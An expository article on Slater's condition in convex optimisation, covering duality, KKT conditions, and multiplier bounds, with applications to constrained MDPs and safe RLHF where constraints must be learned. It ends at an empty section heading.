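# Slater's condition and strictly feasible points in optimisation with learned constraints

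## Constrained problems whose constraints have to be learned

Constrained optimisation means making one quantity as small or as large as possible while keeping other quantities within limits. The classical theory assumes that the limits are given as formulas. In many current applications, nobody has the formula. For example, people can measure how hot a machine runs, or judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, but cannot write down the function that determines it. Proofs about these newer problems rely heavily on Slater's condition, an assumption from the classical theory that at least one option satisfies every limit with room to spare.

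The standard form of the problem is

minimise f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

Here x is what we choose (usually a list of numbers), f is the objective, and each g_i is a constraint function. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a manufacturer who tunes a machine's settings and must not let it overheat and break. Say the limit is 80 °C. Then x holds the settings, f(x) is the cost per part, and g(x) is the running temperature minus 80, so a setting that runs at 74 °C has g(x) = −6. The feasible set consists of every x that satisfies all the constraints. A constraint is active at x if g_i(x) = 0 and slack if g_i(x) < 0.

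A set is convex when the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex when the segment joining any two points of its graph lies on or above the graph. If f and all the g_i are convex, the feasible set is also convex, and the problem is called convex. Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global one, so a method that reaches a local minimum has solved the problem.

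### Multipliers and duality

The classical way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ_1 g_1(x) + … + λ_m g_m(x),

where each λ_i ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable: a charge per unit of violation, and equally a rebate per unit of slack. For fixed prices, the dual function θ(λ) is the smallest value L(x, λ) takes over all x, feasible or not.

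At any feasible x the added terms are zero or negative, so L(x, λ) ≤ f(x). Therefore θ(λ) cannot exceed p*, the optimal value of the original problem. This is weak duality, and it needs no assumption about f or g. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers λ ≥ 0 that maximise this lower bound, and its optimal value is d*. Strong duality means that d* = p*.

Strong duality can fail. Suppose x must be 0 or 1, and the task is to minimise x subject to x ≥ ½. Only x = 1 is feasible, so p* = 1. The Lagrangian is λ/2 at x = 0 and 1 − λ/2 at x = 1. The smaller of these is at most ½, which it reaches at λ = 1, so d* = ½ and the duality gap is ½.

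Convex problems usually behave better. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, work through this one:

- Minimise x² + 1 subject to (x − 3)(x − 4) ≤ 0. The feasible set is the interval from 3 to 4, so x* = 3 and p* = 10.
- The dual function is θ(λ) = 12λ + 1 − 49λ²/(4(1 + λ)), which is largest at λ* = 6, where d* = 10.

The 6 really is a price. Loosen the limit from 0 to 0.01 and the best value falls by about 0.06.

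The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions characterise a solution together with its prices. William Karush derived them in a 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951. There are four:

- x is feasible;
- every λ_i is nonnegative;
- λ_i g_i(x) = 0 for every i, so a slack constraint has price zero (complementary slackness);
- ∇f(x) + λ_1 ∇g_1(x) + … + λ_m ∇g_m(x) = 0, where ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector of slopes (stationarity).

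In the example, the slope of the objective at 3 is 6, the slope of the constraint is −1, and 6 + 6·(−1) = 0. For a convex problem with differentiable functions, any point and multipliers that meet all four conditions are optimal. The converse, that every optimum has such multipliers, needs an extra regularity assumption on the constraints, called a constraint qualification. Slater's condition is one of the best known.

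### When nobody can write the constraint down

The discussion so far assumes a known formula for g. If g is unknown, the learner choosing x has only an estimate of it and perhaps a confidence radius, which bounds the estimate's error with a stated probability. Suppose the estimated machine temperature is 79 °C with a radius of 2 °C. The true temperature could be anywhere from 77 to 81 °C, so the data don't settle whether the setting is feasible. This problem arises near the boundary of the feasible set, where the settings with the best objective values tend to be.

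Some standard tools also stop working. Usmanova and colleagues point out that projection, which moves an infeasible point to the nearest feasible one, needs at least an approximate model of the feasible set, and here that model is missing. They also note that a constraint can be unknown even when its rule is explicit. An engineer may know exactly which positions a robot must avoid, but without knowing exactly how motor commands affect its position, the engineer cannot know which policies (rules for choosing actions) will avoid them.

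In the most favourable arrangement, the learner gets its estimate by choosing a point and measuring there. In Usmanova and colleagues' setting, each measurement returns noisy values of the objective and the constraints, and sometimes noisy gradients. A measurement can also be a person's yes-or-no answer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers training a language model to be helpful while keeping its harmlessness above a threshold. The learner runs a version of the model, and evaluators say whether each response meets the standard. The learner then converts the share of yeses back into a number using a link function, an assumed curve that relates a response's distance from the threshold to the chance of a yes.

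A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose what data to collect. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies this setting with pairwise preferences. A reference policy produces two responses to each prompt, and two groups of people each indicate which response they prefer. The goal is to maximise one group's welfare while keeping the average welfare of the other, protected group above a minimum.

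Comparisons reveal only differences, though. If two responses are worth 1 and 3 to the protected group, its members will choose between them exactly as they would if the values were 101 and 103. Yet neither response meets a minimum of 50 on the first scale, and both meet it on the second. The threshold therefore means nothing until someone fixes the zero of the scale. Requiring a minimum gain over the reference policy avoids this problem, but as Latham and Moharrami say, that is a different constraint. It makes the protected group's guarantee depend on what the reference policy already gave them. The yes-or-no judgements that Chen and colleagues use also avoid the problem, since each one compares a response with the threshold itself.

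Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, study which policies can be guaranteed safe from demonstrations known to be safe, without any measurements of the constraints. The constraints limit expected total costs, so a policy that chooses at random among safe policies is also safe in expectation. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations. The researchers prove that this is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe, because for every policy outside it, some constraints fit all the demonstrations and rule that policy out.

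To learn more than this, one has to assume that the demonstrators were good at their task as well as safe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, take the demonstrators' objective as known and reason that any cheaper route than theirs must break the constraint, or they would have taken it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, add the KKT conditions. The small example above shows the idea. Someone who is minimising x² + 1 and settles on x = 3, when x = 2 would be cheaper, is not at a flat spot of the objective. Stationarity then requires a positive multiplier, and complementary slackness puts the constraint's boundary at 3. (The choice reveals nothing about the other end of the feasible set, which could be at 4 or at 40.)

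Zhang and colleagues train a neural network on evidence of this kind. They also simulate higher-reward variations on the demonstrations and presume that these violate the constraints, so nobody has to commit a real violation. The method's weakness is that it assumes demonstrators are competent. It cannot distinguish a demonstrator who overlooked a better route from one who avoided it because a rule forbade it.

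### How strictly the constraint has to hold

When a constraint is estimated, a guarantee that the solution satisfies it can mean several things. Relaxed satisfaction lets the returned solution exceed the limit by a small tolerance, so g(x) ≤ ε, while exact satisfaction requires g(x) ≤ 0. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) defines both for sequential decisions. Both definitions also require the objective to be within ε of the best possible, and the whole guarantee to hold with high probability. With a limit of 80 °C and ε = 0.5, a final setting that runs the machine at 80.4 °C meets the relaxed standard but not the exact one.

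They call exact satisfaction "strict feasibility", and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) uses the term the same way. The term is unfortunate because a strictly feasible point is one where every inequality constraint holds with strict inequality. A setting that runs at exactly 80 °C meets the exact standard but is not a strictly feasible point.

Neither standard restricts the points tried during learning, so a manufacturer could burn out ten machines while searching for a perfect setting and still meet both. Safety during learning requires every point tried to satisfy the constraints. Chen and colleagues apply this requirement even to the slightly altered copies of the current model that their learner runs to estimate slopes, using evaluators' feedback on the copies' responses.

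Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) observe in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that meeting this standard is almost impossible without prior knowledge of the environment, since the only way to discover that an action is unsafe is to take it. Chen and colleagues accordingly assume a known starting policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin. Yang and colleagues see no need for the standard where a faithful simulator or a large existing dataset is available, because the learner can then make its mistakes without causing harm.

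The protection each of these standards gives depends on what g measures. Latham and Moharrami's constraint concerns an average over prompts, and they state that meeting it guarantees nothing about any particular prompt or response.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Much of the work on learned constraints concerns decisions made in sequence, usually modelled as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. The CMDP adds one or more costs and asks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep each expected total cost within its limit. The best policy generally has to randomise, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for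 Constrained MDPs*. Suppose there is a single state, one action has reward 1 and cost 1, another has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per step may be at most ½. The best policy then chooses each action with probability ½. Mixing off and on in equal parts would close the duality gap in the switch example in the same way. The problem is not convex in the policy's parameters, but it becomes convex when written in terms of the policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a), which records how often the policy takes action a in state s. This is a long-run frequency or, when later steps count for less, an expected discounted number of visits. Expected reward is the sum of μ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, and expected cost is the sum of μ(s, a) c(s, a), so both are linear in μ. When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible discounted occupancy measures form a polytope, a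 region with flat faces, described by linear flow equations. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) recounts that every μ in this region comes from some policy, namely the one that chooses a in state s with probability proportional to μ(s, a). The CMDP is therefore a linear program, in which each cost limit is one linear inequality.

The coin-tossing policy uses its whole cost allowance, and x* = 3 is an endpoint of the feasible interval from 3 to 4. This is typical. If every constraint is slack at the optimum of a convex problem, the same point is optimal without the constraints, so a constraint that changes the answer must hold with equality at the optimum. In the small example, x = 3.5 is strictly feasible, with g(3.5) = −0.25, but its value is 13.25 and the minimum is 10. Much of the theory nevertheless assumes that a point like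 3.5 exists. Why should the existence of such a point matter for finding the optimum?

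## What Slater's condition requires

The point 3.5 matters because it is strictly feasible, and one strictly feasible point in a convex problem guarantees that some Lagrange multiplier makes the dual value equal to the optimum. Convexity alone does not guarantee this. Without a strictly feasible point, the best dual value can fall short of the optimum, or the dual values can approach the optimum without any multiplier reaching it.

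To state the condition exactly, write the convex problem as

minimise f(x) over x in D, subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and Ax = b.

Here D is the convex set on which all the functions are defined, f and the g_i are convex, and Ax = b collects the equality constraints, which have to be linear. Slater's condition requires the relative interior of D to contain a point x̃ with g_i(x̃) < 0 for every i and Ax̃ = b. The relative interior is the interior of D within the smallest flat space containing D. For example, the relative interior of a line segment on a page is the segment without its endpoints, even though the segment has no interior in the plane of the page. The margin of x̃ is the smallest of the numbers −g_i(x̃), so the point 3.5 has a margin of 0.25.

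A relaxed form of the condition treats affine constraints, whose functions are linear apart from a constant, differently. They need only hold at x̃, while every other inequality must hold strictly there. All the constraints of a linear program are affine, so it meets the relaxed condition whenever it has a feasible point. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program in its occupancy measures, so strong duality does not require a strictly feasible policy. Such a policy is still needed to keep the multipliers bounded.

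Slater's condition requires a single point x̃ that satisfies all the constraints strictly. In a convex problem, averaging feasible points can produce one. Suppose that g_1 = −2 and g_2 = 0 at one feasible point, and g_1 = 0 and g_2 = −4 at another. By convexity, g_1 ≤ −1 and g_2 ≤ −2 at the midpoint. The same averaging works for any finite number of constraints, so a feasible convex problem lacks a strictly feasible point only if some particular constraint equals zero at every feasible point.

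Bandeira and colleagues state what follows from the condition. If a convex problem satisfies it, then d* = p*, and if p* is finite, some λ* attains the dual optimum, so that θ(λ*) = p*. The theorem guarantees the price, though not a solution: minimising e^(−x) subject to −x ≤ 0 has the multiplier 0, but e^(−x) approaches its lowest value without any x reaching it. When an optimal x* does exist, and there are only inequality constraints, the chain

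f(x*) = θ(λ*) ≤ L(x*, λ*) ≤ f(x*)

forces equality throughout. Equality on the right gives complementary slackness. Equality in the middle means that x* minimises the Lagrangian at the prices λ*, and for differentiable functions on an open D this gives stationarity. All four KKT conditions therefore hold at x*.

### From Kuhn and Tucker to Slater

Tucker presented the theory he had developed with Kuhn at a symposium in Berkeley in the summer of 1950, as Kjeldsen (2000) relates in *A Contextualized Historical Analysis of the Kuhn–Tucker Theorem in Nonlinear Programming*. They already knew that multipliers can fail to exist, and their paper *Nonlinear Programming* gives the example of maximising x_1 subject to x_2 ≤ (1 − x_1)³, with x_1 and x_2 nonnegative. The feasible region narrows to a cusp at (1, 0), which is the optimum. In the standard form the objective is −x_1, with gradient (−1, 0).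 The two active constraints at the optimum, x_2 − (1 − x_1)³ ≤ 0 and −x_2 ≤ 0, have gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1). No combination of these constraint gradients cancels the objective's gradient, so no multipliers satisfy the stationarity condition.

To fix this, they added an assumption called the constraint qualification. It requires that, at every boundary point, each direction that satisfies the active constraints to first order is the starting direction of some curve inside the feasible set. The assumption fails at the spike, where the direction (1, 0) satisfies the constraints to first order but leads straight out of the feasible set. Checking the assumption requires examining the whole boundary, and all the functions must have gradients.

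Morton Slater's *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* followed within months. It is dated 7 November 1950 and was a discussion paper of the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. Giorgi and Kjeldsen (2014) reprint it in *Traces and Emergence of Nonlinear Programming*. Kuhn and Tucker had guessed that their results would hold without differentiability. Slater proved this, replacing their constraint qualification with the assumption that there is a point at which every constraint holds strictly. He wrote that this assumption "may possibly be weakened, but certainly not dispensed with altogether". His counterexample amounts to minimising 1 − x subject to (x − 1)² ≤ 0.

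Slater's theorem was broader in one respect than the version in today's textbooks, because it required only a property, weaker than convexity, that relates the objective to the constraints. One of Slater's examples amounts to minimising x² − 1 over x ≥ 0 subject to x² + x − 2 ≥ 0, where the constraint function is not convex in the standard form. The multiplier is 2/3, because x² − 1 − (2/3)(x² + x − 2) equals (x − 1)²/3, which is never below the optimal value of 0.

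Slater's original condition could not be met with equality constraints, because h(x) = 0 has to be written as h(x) ≤ 0 and −h(x) ≤ 0, which cannot both hold strictly. Hirofumi Uzawa's 1958 paper, also in Giorgi and Kjeldsen's collection, solved this for linear constraints by allowing them to hold with equality at every feasible point. Uzawa proved the result by separating two convex sets with a hyperplane, now the usual proof, whereas Slater had relied on a minimax theorem from game theory.

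### Why a strictly feasible point produces a multiplier

Suppose the problem has only inequality constraints and p* is finite. Let C be the set of all (u, t) such that some x in D has g_i(x) ≤ u_i for every i and f(x) ≤ t. A point (u, t) is in C if changing the constraint limits from 0 to u allows an objective value of at most t. With one constraint, C is a region of the plane, with u on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis.

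C is convex. If x reaches (u, t) and x′ reaches (u′, t′), then the midpoint of x and x′ reaches the midpoint of the two pairs, because f and the g_i are convex.

Now consider the ray of points (0, t) with t < p*. None of them is in C, because a point of C on that ray would come from a feasible x that beats the optimum. The ray and C are therefore disjoint convex sets, and in finitely many dimensions some hyperplane separates any two such sets. In other words, there are numbers λ_1, …, λ_m and μ, not all zero, for which λ_1 u_1 + … + λ_m u_m + μt is at least as large everywhere on C as anywhere on the ray. None of these numbers can be negative: raising any u_i or t keeps a point in C, and a negative coefficient would then drive the sum to minus infinity. Since the ray comes arbitrarily close to height p*, every x in D satisfies

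μ f(x) + λ_1 g_1(x) + … + λ_m g_m(x) ≥ μ p*.

The argument so far has not used a strictly feasible point. It gives almost a Lagrange multiplier, except that the objective has its own multiplier, μ, which might be zero. If μ is zero, the hyperplane is vertical and f drops out of the inequality, which then gives no information about the optimum. Karush's thesis already contains a local result with a multiplier on the objective, and, as Kjeldsen notes, Karush called a point abnormal if that multiplier is zero there.

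Suppose μ = 0. The inequality becomes λ_1 g_1(x) + … + λ_m g_m(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D, including x̃. But every g_i(x̃) is negative and every λ_i is nonnegative, so the sum at x̃ is nonnegative only if every λ_i is 0. Then all the coefficients, including μ, are 0, which contradicts the choice of hyperplane. Therefore μ > 0.

Dividing the inequality by μ and writing λ_i* for λ_i/μ gives L(x, λ*) ≥ p* for every x in D, so θ(λ*) ≥ p*. Weak duality gives θ(λ*) ≤ p*, so θ(λ*) = p*. The duality gap is therefore zero, and λ* attains the dual optimum.

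In the example from the previous section, the boundary of C passes through (0, 10). The line t = 10 − 6u touches C there without cutting it, since f(x) + 6g(x) = 7(x − 3)² + 10 ≥ 10. The vertical line u = 0 does cut C, because x = 3.5 contributes the point (−0.25, 13.25) on its left and x = 0 contributes (12, 1) on its right.

Bandeira and colleagues write that the proof also needs x̃ to give C a relative interior, so that the separation theorem applies. It does not, because every nonempty convex set in finitely many dimensions has a relative interior. C even has a full interior, since it contains everything above and to the right of each of its points. Border's *Constrained maxima and saddlepoints* (2016) organises the proof more accurately. It first derives the inequality with μ, which requires no strictly feasible point, and then uses Slater's condition only to show that μ is positive.

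Equality constraints add coordinates w = Ax − b, with coefficients ν of either sign. If μ = 0, the point x̃ again forces every λ_i to zero, which leaves ν·(Ax − b) ≥ 0 on all of D, with the value 0 at x̃. Because this expression is affine and x̃ is in the relative interior of D, it must be zero throughout D; this could fail if x̃ were on the edge. The hyperplane would then contain both sets entirely, but we can always choose one that does not, which rules out μ = 0.

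Affine constraints are exempt from the strictness requirement. Border explains that in a linear problem C has flat faces, so even when a vertical hyperplane touches it at the optimum, a non-vertical one does too. For example, when minimising x subject to −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0, only x = 0 is feasible, and no point is strictly feasible. The Lagrangian is (1 − λ_1 + λ_2)x, whose minimum is 0 whenever λ_1 = 1 + λ_2. So (1, 0) and (101, 100) are both valid pairs of multipliers, and the multipliers can be arbitrarily large.

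### Problems that test the definition

The problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 violates Slater's condition, because no x satisfies x² < 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so p* = 0. For λ > 0 the Lagrangian x + λx² is smallest at x = −1/(2λ), which gives the dual function θ(λ) = −1/(4λ). This approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no optimal multiplier exists. Stationarity also fails at x = 0, since it would require 1 + λ·0 = 0.

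Loosening the limit from 0 to 0.01 moves the best x to −0.1, an improvement of 10 per unit of loosening. Loosening it to only 0.0001 moves the best x to −0.01, an improvement of 100 per unit. This rate grows without bound as the limit approaches 0, so the Lagrange multiplier at a limit of exactly 0 would have to be infinite, and the boundary of C is vertical at the optimum.

The problem of minimising e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, with y > 0, is convex but has a duality gap of 1. The constraint forces x = 0, so p* = 1. The Lagrangian e^(−x) + λx²/y is always positive, but along the curve y = x³ it equals e^(−x) + λ/x, which tends to 0 as x grows. The dual function θ(λ) is therefore 0 for every λ ≥ 0, so d* = 0.

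The optimal value here jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as the limit u rises above 0, because taking x large enough and setting y = x²/u brings the objective as close to 0 as one likes. If the constraint had to be learned, an error of one billionth in the limit would be enough to cause this jump, which no finite Lagrange multiplier can account for.

**Describe the interval from −1 to 1 in different ways.** Bandeira and colleagues gloss Slater's condition as the feasible set having a non-empty interior relative to its affine hull, the smallest flat space around it. That is too weak. The single point {0} in the first problem above is its own relative interior, and Slater's condition fails there. Even an ordinary interior is not enough. Consider three constraints that all describe the same interval, and minimise x over it, so that p* = −1:

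- |x| − 1 ≤ 0 has the strictly feasible point 0, with a margin of 1. The only multiplier is λ = 1.
- max(0, |x| − 1) ≤ 0 has no strictly feasible point, since the function is never negative. Every λ ≥ 1 is a multiplier.
- max(0, |x| − 1)² ≤ 0 has no strictly feasible point either, and no multiplier. At x = −1 − s the Lagrangian is −1 − s + λs², which dips to −1 − 1/(4λ).

Slater's condition is therefore a property of the constraint functions, not of the feasible set they define, so it can depend on what is measured. The manufacturer from the previous section can record the temperature minus 80 or the number of degrees above 80. Both measures classify every setting the same way, but the second is 0 for a machine at 60 °C and for one at 79.9 °C, so the data no longer show how far each is below the limit.

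No policy is strictly feasible when a nonnegative cost must have an expected value of at most zero, because the expected cost can never be below zero. A rule that unsafe events must never happen often takes this form. Each unsafe event costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the expected total cost may not exceed 0.

In a finite CMDP the relaxed condition still applies. Suppose the limit in the previous section's single-state example is lowered from ½ to 0, and let p be the probability of the costly action. Maximising reward then means minimising −p subject to p ≤ 0. The Lagrangian (λ − 1)p has minimum 0 over p between 0 and 1 for every λ ≥ 1, so there is no duality gap, but the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. Neural-network policies usually turn scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every action a positive probability, and no such policy can satisfy p ≤ 0.

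Raising the limit from 0 to some b > 0 can restore a strictly feasible point, but the margin cannot exceed b. If the designer tolerates one unsafe event in 10,000 episodes, the margin is at most 0.0001.

The problem of minimising −x subject to x³ ≤ 0 has a strictly feasible point but no multiplier. The feasible points are those with x ≤ 0, the optimum is x = 0, and x = −1 is strictly feasible with a margin of 1. Stationarity at 0 would require −1 + λ·0 = 0, which no λ satisfies. Duality also fails. The Lagrangian −x + λx³ has no lower bound for any λ ≥ 0, so d* is minus infinity. This happens because x³ is not convex, so C is not convex and there may be no hyperplane separating it from the ray. Replacing x³ ≤ 0 with x ≤ 0 leaves the feasible set unchanged and gives a multiplier of 1. Kuhn and Tucker's spike fails in the same way as the x³ problem, even though the point (0.5, 0.05) satisfies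 all of its constraints strictly.

In a non-convex problem, a strictly feasible point does not guarantee that multipliers exist. Applying Slater's condition there requires another source of convexity, which CMDP theory gets by optimising over occupancy measures instead of policy parameters.

### Neighbouring conditions

Authors sometimes treat several similar properties as interchangeable with Slater's condition. *First-Order Optimality Conditions for Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints* (2026) defines the two best-known local ones. The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) holds at a feasible point if the gradients of the active inequalities and the equalities are linearly independent. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ) holds at a feasible point if the gradients of the equalities are linearly independent and some direction preserves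 the equalities while strictly decreasing every active inequality.

The table compares these properties for a convex problem with a finite optimal value and differentiable inequality constraints on the whole space, without equalities.

| Property | Does it follow from Slater's condition? | Does Slater's condition follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some point is feasible | Yes | No: x² ≤ 0 |
| The feasible set has an interior | Yes | No: max(0, x)² ≤ 0 |
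| Strong duality | Yes | No: minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0 |
| MFCQ at some feasible point | Yes, and at every other | Yes |
| LICQ at a given feasible point | No: x ≤ 0 and 2x ≤ 0, at 0 | Yes |
| The multipliers form a non-empty, bounded set | Yes | Yes |

Slater's condition is equivalent to MFCQ when the constraints are convex. *Optimality conditions in convex multiobjective SIP* (2016) contains the proof that Slater's condition implies MFCQ. If x̃ is strictly feasible and g_i is active at any feasible point x, then convexity gives ∇g_i(x)·(x̃ − x) ≤ g_i(x̃) − g_i(x) < 0, so the direction from x towards x̃ decreases every active constraint. Conversely, if some direction decreases all the active constraints at x, a short enough step along it makes them negative and keeps the slack ones negative, so the new point is strictly feasible.

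Only the first step uses convexity, and it can fail without it, as it does for the constraint x³ ≤ 0. The problem has strictly feasible points, but the slope of x³ at 0 is zero, so no direction decreases the constraint to first order and MFCQ fails at the optimum. Analyses of algorithms for non-convex problems therefore cannot rely on a single strictly feasible point. *Constraint Qualifications and Regularity Conditions for Nonlinear Constraint Systems* (2026) compares the assumptions they make. Some analyses impose LICQ at every feasible point, some only at the points where the algorithm's iterates accumulate, and some impose a uniform version of MFCQ at every feasible point.

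LICQ implies MFCQ, because when the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent, some direction d satisfies ∇g_i(x)·d = −1 for all of them. MFCQ can hold without LICQ, for example when a problem includes the same constraint twice. With x ≤ 0 and 2x ≤ 0, the direction −1 decreases both constraints, but their gradients, 1 and 2, are linearly dependent. Minimising −x under these constraints gives nonnegative multipliers with λ_1 + 2λ_2 = 1. These form a line segment, so the multipliers are bounded but not unique.

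That example fits a general pattern in which stronger qualifications restrict the set of multipliers more. *Intrinsic formulation of KKT conditions and constraint qualifications on smooth manifolds* (2018) collects the results for all objectives that have a local minimum at a given point. LICQ holds exactly when every such objective has a single vector of multipliers. MFCQ makes each objective's set of multipliers compact (closed and bounded). The Guignard constraint qualification is the weakest assumption that guarantees a multiplier for every such objective.

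Guignard's condition requires two sets of directions at a feasible point to have the same polar cone. The first set contains the directions along which other feasible points approach it, and the second contains those that satisfy the active constraints to first order. A set's polar cone consists of the vectors that make no acute angle with any direction in the set. With the constraint x² ≤ 0, the condition fails at x = 0, because no other feasible points approach from either side but both directions satisfy the constraint to first order. For affine constraints the two sets always coincide, which is another way to see why Slater's condition requires these constraints only to hold, not to hold strictly.

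Gauvin proved in *A necessary and sufficient regularity condition to have bounded multipliers in nonconvex programming* (1977) that, at a local minimum, MFCQ holds if and only if the set of Lagrange multipliers is non-empty and bounded. In the convex case, the vertical hyperplane from the proof of strong duality explains the result. If there is no strictly feasible point, there are weights η_i ≥ 0, not all zero, with η_1 g_1(x) + … + η_m g_m(x) ≥ 0 for every x. Adding any positive multiple of η to a multiplier λ* cannot lower the Lagrangian, so the sum is also a multiplier and the set is unbounded. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) calls such an η a singular Lagrange multiplier.

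When a strictly feasible point x̃ exists, no such η is possible, since the weighted sum would be negative at x̃. Border proves that, for convex constraints, Slater's condition is equivalent to one that goes back to Samuel Karlin, which requires that for every choice of nonnegative weights that are not all zero, some point makes the weighted sum of the constraints negative. Karlin's condition looks weaker because the point may differ from one choice of weights to the next.

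A bounded set of multipliers can still contain very large ones. For any δ > 0, the problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ δ satisfies Slater's condition and has exactly one multiplier, 1/(2√δ). This multiplier is 5 when δ = 0.01 and 500 when δ = 0.000001.

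## What the size of the margin controls

When we minimise x subject to x² ≤ δ, the multiplier is 1/(2√δ). It grows without limit as δ approaches 0 and the feasible set shrinks to a single point. If we write δ as ε², the feasible set runs from −ε to ε, the optimum is x* = −ε with p* = −ε, and the only multiplier is 1/(2ε). Here ε is half the width of the feasible set, not the tolerance of relaxed satisfaction. The point 0 is strictly feasible with a margin of ε².

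For a general convex problem, let x̃ be a strictly feasible point with margin ν, so that g_i(x̃) ≤ −ν for every i. Let Δ = f(x̃) − p* be the difference between the objective value at x̃ and the optimal value. The ratio Δ/ν limits both the size of the multipliers and the loss in objective value when a learner tightens the constraints to allow for errors.

### A bound on the multipliers

Slater's condition guarantees multipliers λ* with θ(λ*) = p*. Since θ(λ*) is the lowest value of the Lagrangian at the prices λ*, it cannot exceed the value at x̃:

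p* = θ(λ*) ≤ f(x̃) + λ_1* g_1(x̃) + … + λ_m* g_m(x̃) ≤ f(x̃) − ν(λ_1* + … + λ_m*).

Rearranging gives

λ_1* + … + λ_m* ≤ (f(x̃) − p*)/ν = Δ/ν.

At x̃, each unit of a multiplier lowers the Lagrangian by at least ν. If the multipliers added up to more than Δ/ν, the Lagrangian at x̃ would fall below p*, and the multipliers could not be optimal. In the example, Δ = ε and ν = ε², so the bound is 1/ε, twice the true multiplier.

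The usual reference for this bound is a lemma in Nedić and Ozdaglar's *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007; journal version 2009). Amir Beck's 2017 textbook *First-Order Methods in Optimization* covers the bound in section 8.5. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) restates Beck's version, which applies to any multipliers λ, optimal or not. If θ(λ) ≥ M, then the multipliers add up to at most (f(x̃) − M)/ν, by the same two steps.

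This version doesn't need convexity. In a problem with a duality gap, M = d* still gives a valid bound on the optimal multipliers, but putting p* in the numerator can give a false one. For example, minimising x over the two values 0 and 1 subject to x ≥ ½ gives d* = ½ and an optimal multiplier of 1. The only feasible point, x̃ = 1, has a margin of ½, so the bound is (1 − ½)/½ = 1, which is exact. With p* = 1 in the numerator, the bound would be 0, which is less than the optimal multiplier.

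The point x̃ also has to lie in D, the set over which θ minimises. *Distributed saddle-point subgradient algorithms with Laplacian averaging* (2015) amends Nedić and Ozdaglar's lemma to require this. For example, the single-state CMDP with a cost limit of 0 minimises −p subject to p ≤ 0, where p is a probability, and every λ ≥ 1 is a multiplier. Using p = −1, which satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1, would wrongly bound the multipliers by 1, but this point is outside D because it is not a probability.

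In a CMDP the numerator is easy to bound. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers discounted rewards between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the total reward is at most 100. If some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.5, the multiplier is then at most 100/0.5 = 200.

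### Which strictly feasible point to use

Every strictly feasible point gives its own bound. The point with the largest margin may not give the smallest bound, because the bound also depends on f(x̃). The table uses ε = 0.1, where the true multiplier is 5. The last column is for the case where p* is unknown and we know only that x is at least −1.

| x̃ | Margin | Δ | Bound, using p* = −0.1 | Bound, using −1 in place of p* |
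|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.09 | 0.0019 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 479 |
| 0.09 | 0.0019 | 0.19 | 100 | 574 |

The point −0.09 has less than a fifth of the largest margin, yet it nearly halves the bound. As x̃ moves towards the optimum at −0.1, the bound falls towards 5. The point 0.09 has the same margin as −0.09 but gives a bound 19 times as large, because it is at the opposite end of the interval from the optimum.

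*Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025) gives two bounds. The first is the most the objective can exceed its optimum on the feasible set, divided by the largest margin. Here it equals 0.2/0.01 = 20. The second depends on the learner's starting point and equals 5.3 for a start at −0.09 and 100 for a start at 0.09, so either bound can be the smaller.

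These comparisons assume that p* is known, but it usually isn't. Sanyal, Thomdapu and Rajawat (2025), in *Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming for Optimization with Functional Constraints*, suggest replacing it with the unconstrained minimum of the objective, if that can be found. The bound stays valid because the unconstrained minimum is never above p*. But the replacement adds an error to the numerator, and this error is also divided by the margin. In the last column the error is 0.9, and the point with the largest margin now gives the best bound.

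A cruder numerator makes the multiplier appear to grow faster than it does as the margin ν shrinks. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) uses 2F/ν, where F bounds the absolute value of the objective. With x between −1 and 1, F = 1, so at ε = 0.01 the formula gives 20,000, although the multiplier is 50. In this family the multiplier grows like 1/√ν because Δ shrinks along with the margin, whereas any formula with a constant numerator grows like 1/ν.

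### The price of tightening

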